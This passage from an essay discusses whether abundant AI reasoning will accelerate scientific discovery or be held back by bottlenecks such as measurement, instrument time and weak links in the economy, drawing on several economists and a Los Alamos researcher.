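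Benjamin Jones's main example of how bottlenecks limit progress is the computer. His takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. AI may take over choosing a hypothesis, since that is itself reasoning, but researchers would still have to wait for tissue samples.

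People disagree in the same way about the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links will restrain any explosion in growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their headline figures as 4% more output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% because he expects machines to take over the weak links sooner. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how long each one will last, and the history of Nobel Prizes can't settle that.

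AI research has bottlenecks too, even though most of it happens on computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, computing power for experiments and data as inputs that could run short. Here too, whether a shortage of one input stops progress depends on how well the others can replace it.

### Will future discoveries resemble past ones?

The historical shares reflect what human scientists achieved when expert time was scarce. A physicist who could properly explore only a few theories in a career had to leave thousands unexplored, and the prize record omits discoveries that nobody had time to make. We therefore can't infer from the shares how many discoveries reasoning could have produced if the time available for expert thinking had been nearly unlimited.

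Abundant AI reasoning would change the mix of discoveries even if toolmaking continued at the same pace. In Greenwald's sample, 58% of awards were for new methods or for work that used them. If all other prize-winning work came ten times as often, that share would drop to about 12%. If AI also produced new methods ten times as fast, the share would stay at 58% and the total number of discoveries would rise tenfold. The historical share is therefore compatible with either a modest or an enormous acceleration. The pace of discovery depends on how much AI speeds up each kind of work, including the design and building of tools.

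DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues, by contrast, that measurement will become more of a constraint as reasoning becomes easier to produce. In what he calls the "scarcity inversion", hypotheses and analyses become abundant, while good questions, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions are scarce. If he is right, the next important discovery might be more likely than past ones to depend on a new tool.

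DeBardeleben accepts that AI should also get better at choosing questions and checking conclusions, since both involve reasoning, but argues that a model can't use a measurement that nobody has made. In his hypothetical search for a material that can survive extreme conditions, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations cut these to 40. The programme picks six to make, and only two fit into the instrument's schedule.

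DeBardeleben is surely right that reasoning can't replace a missing measurement. But AI can make each hour on an instrument more productive, so scarce instrument time doesn't have to mean few discoveries. If one experiment in 50 used to give an important result and better choices raise that to one in five, the same number of experiments produces ten times as many important results. That is easier in a search among known kinds of material than for a surprise such as X-rays, which nobody would have known to look for. His employer also has an interest in the argument, since he concludes that laboratories with distinctive facilities will become more valuable.

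Some evidence suggests that the mix is already changing. According to cpwalker, a study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by 4.6%. AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. Those who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. The narrowing is small, but if it continues, the share of discoveries from new tools could fall for a while even if the most important remaining questions need new measurements.
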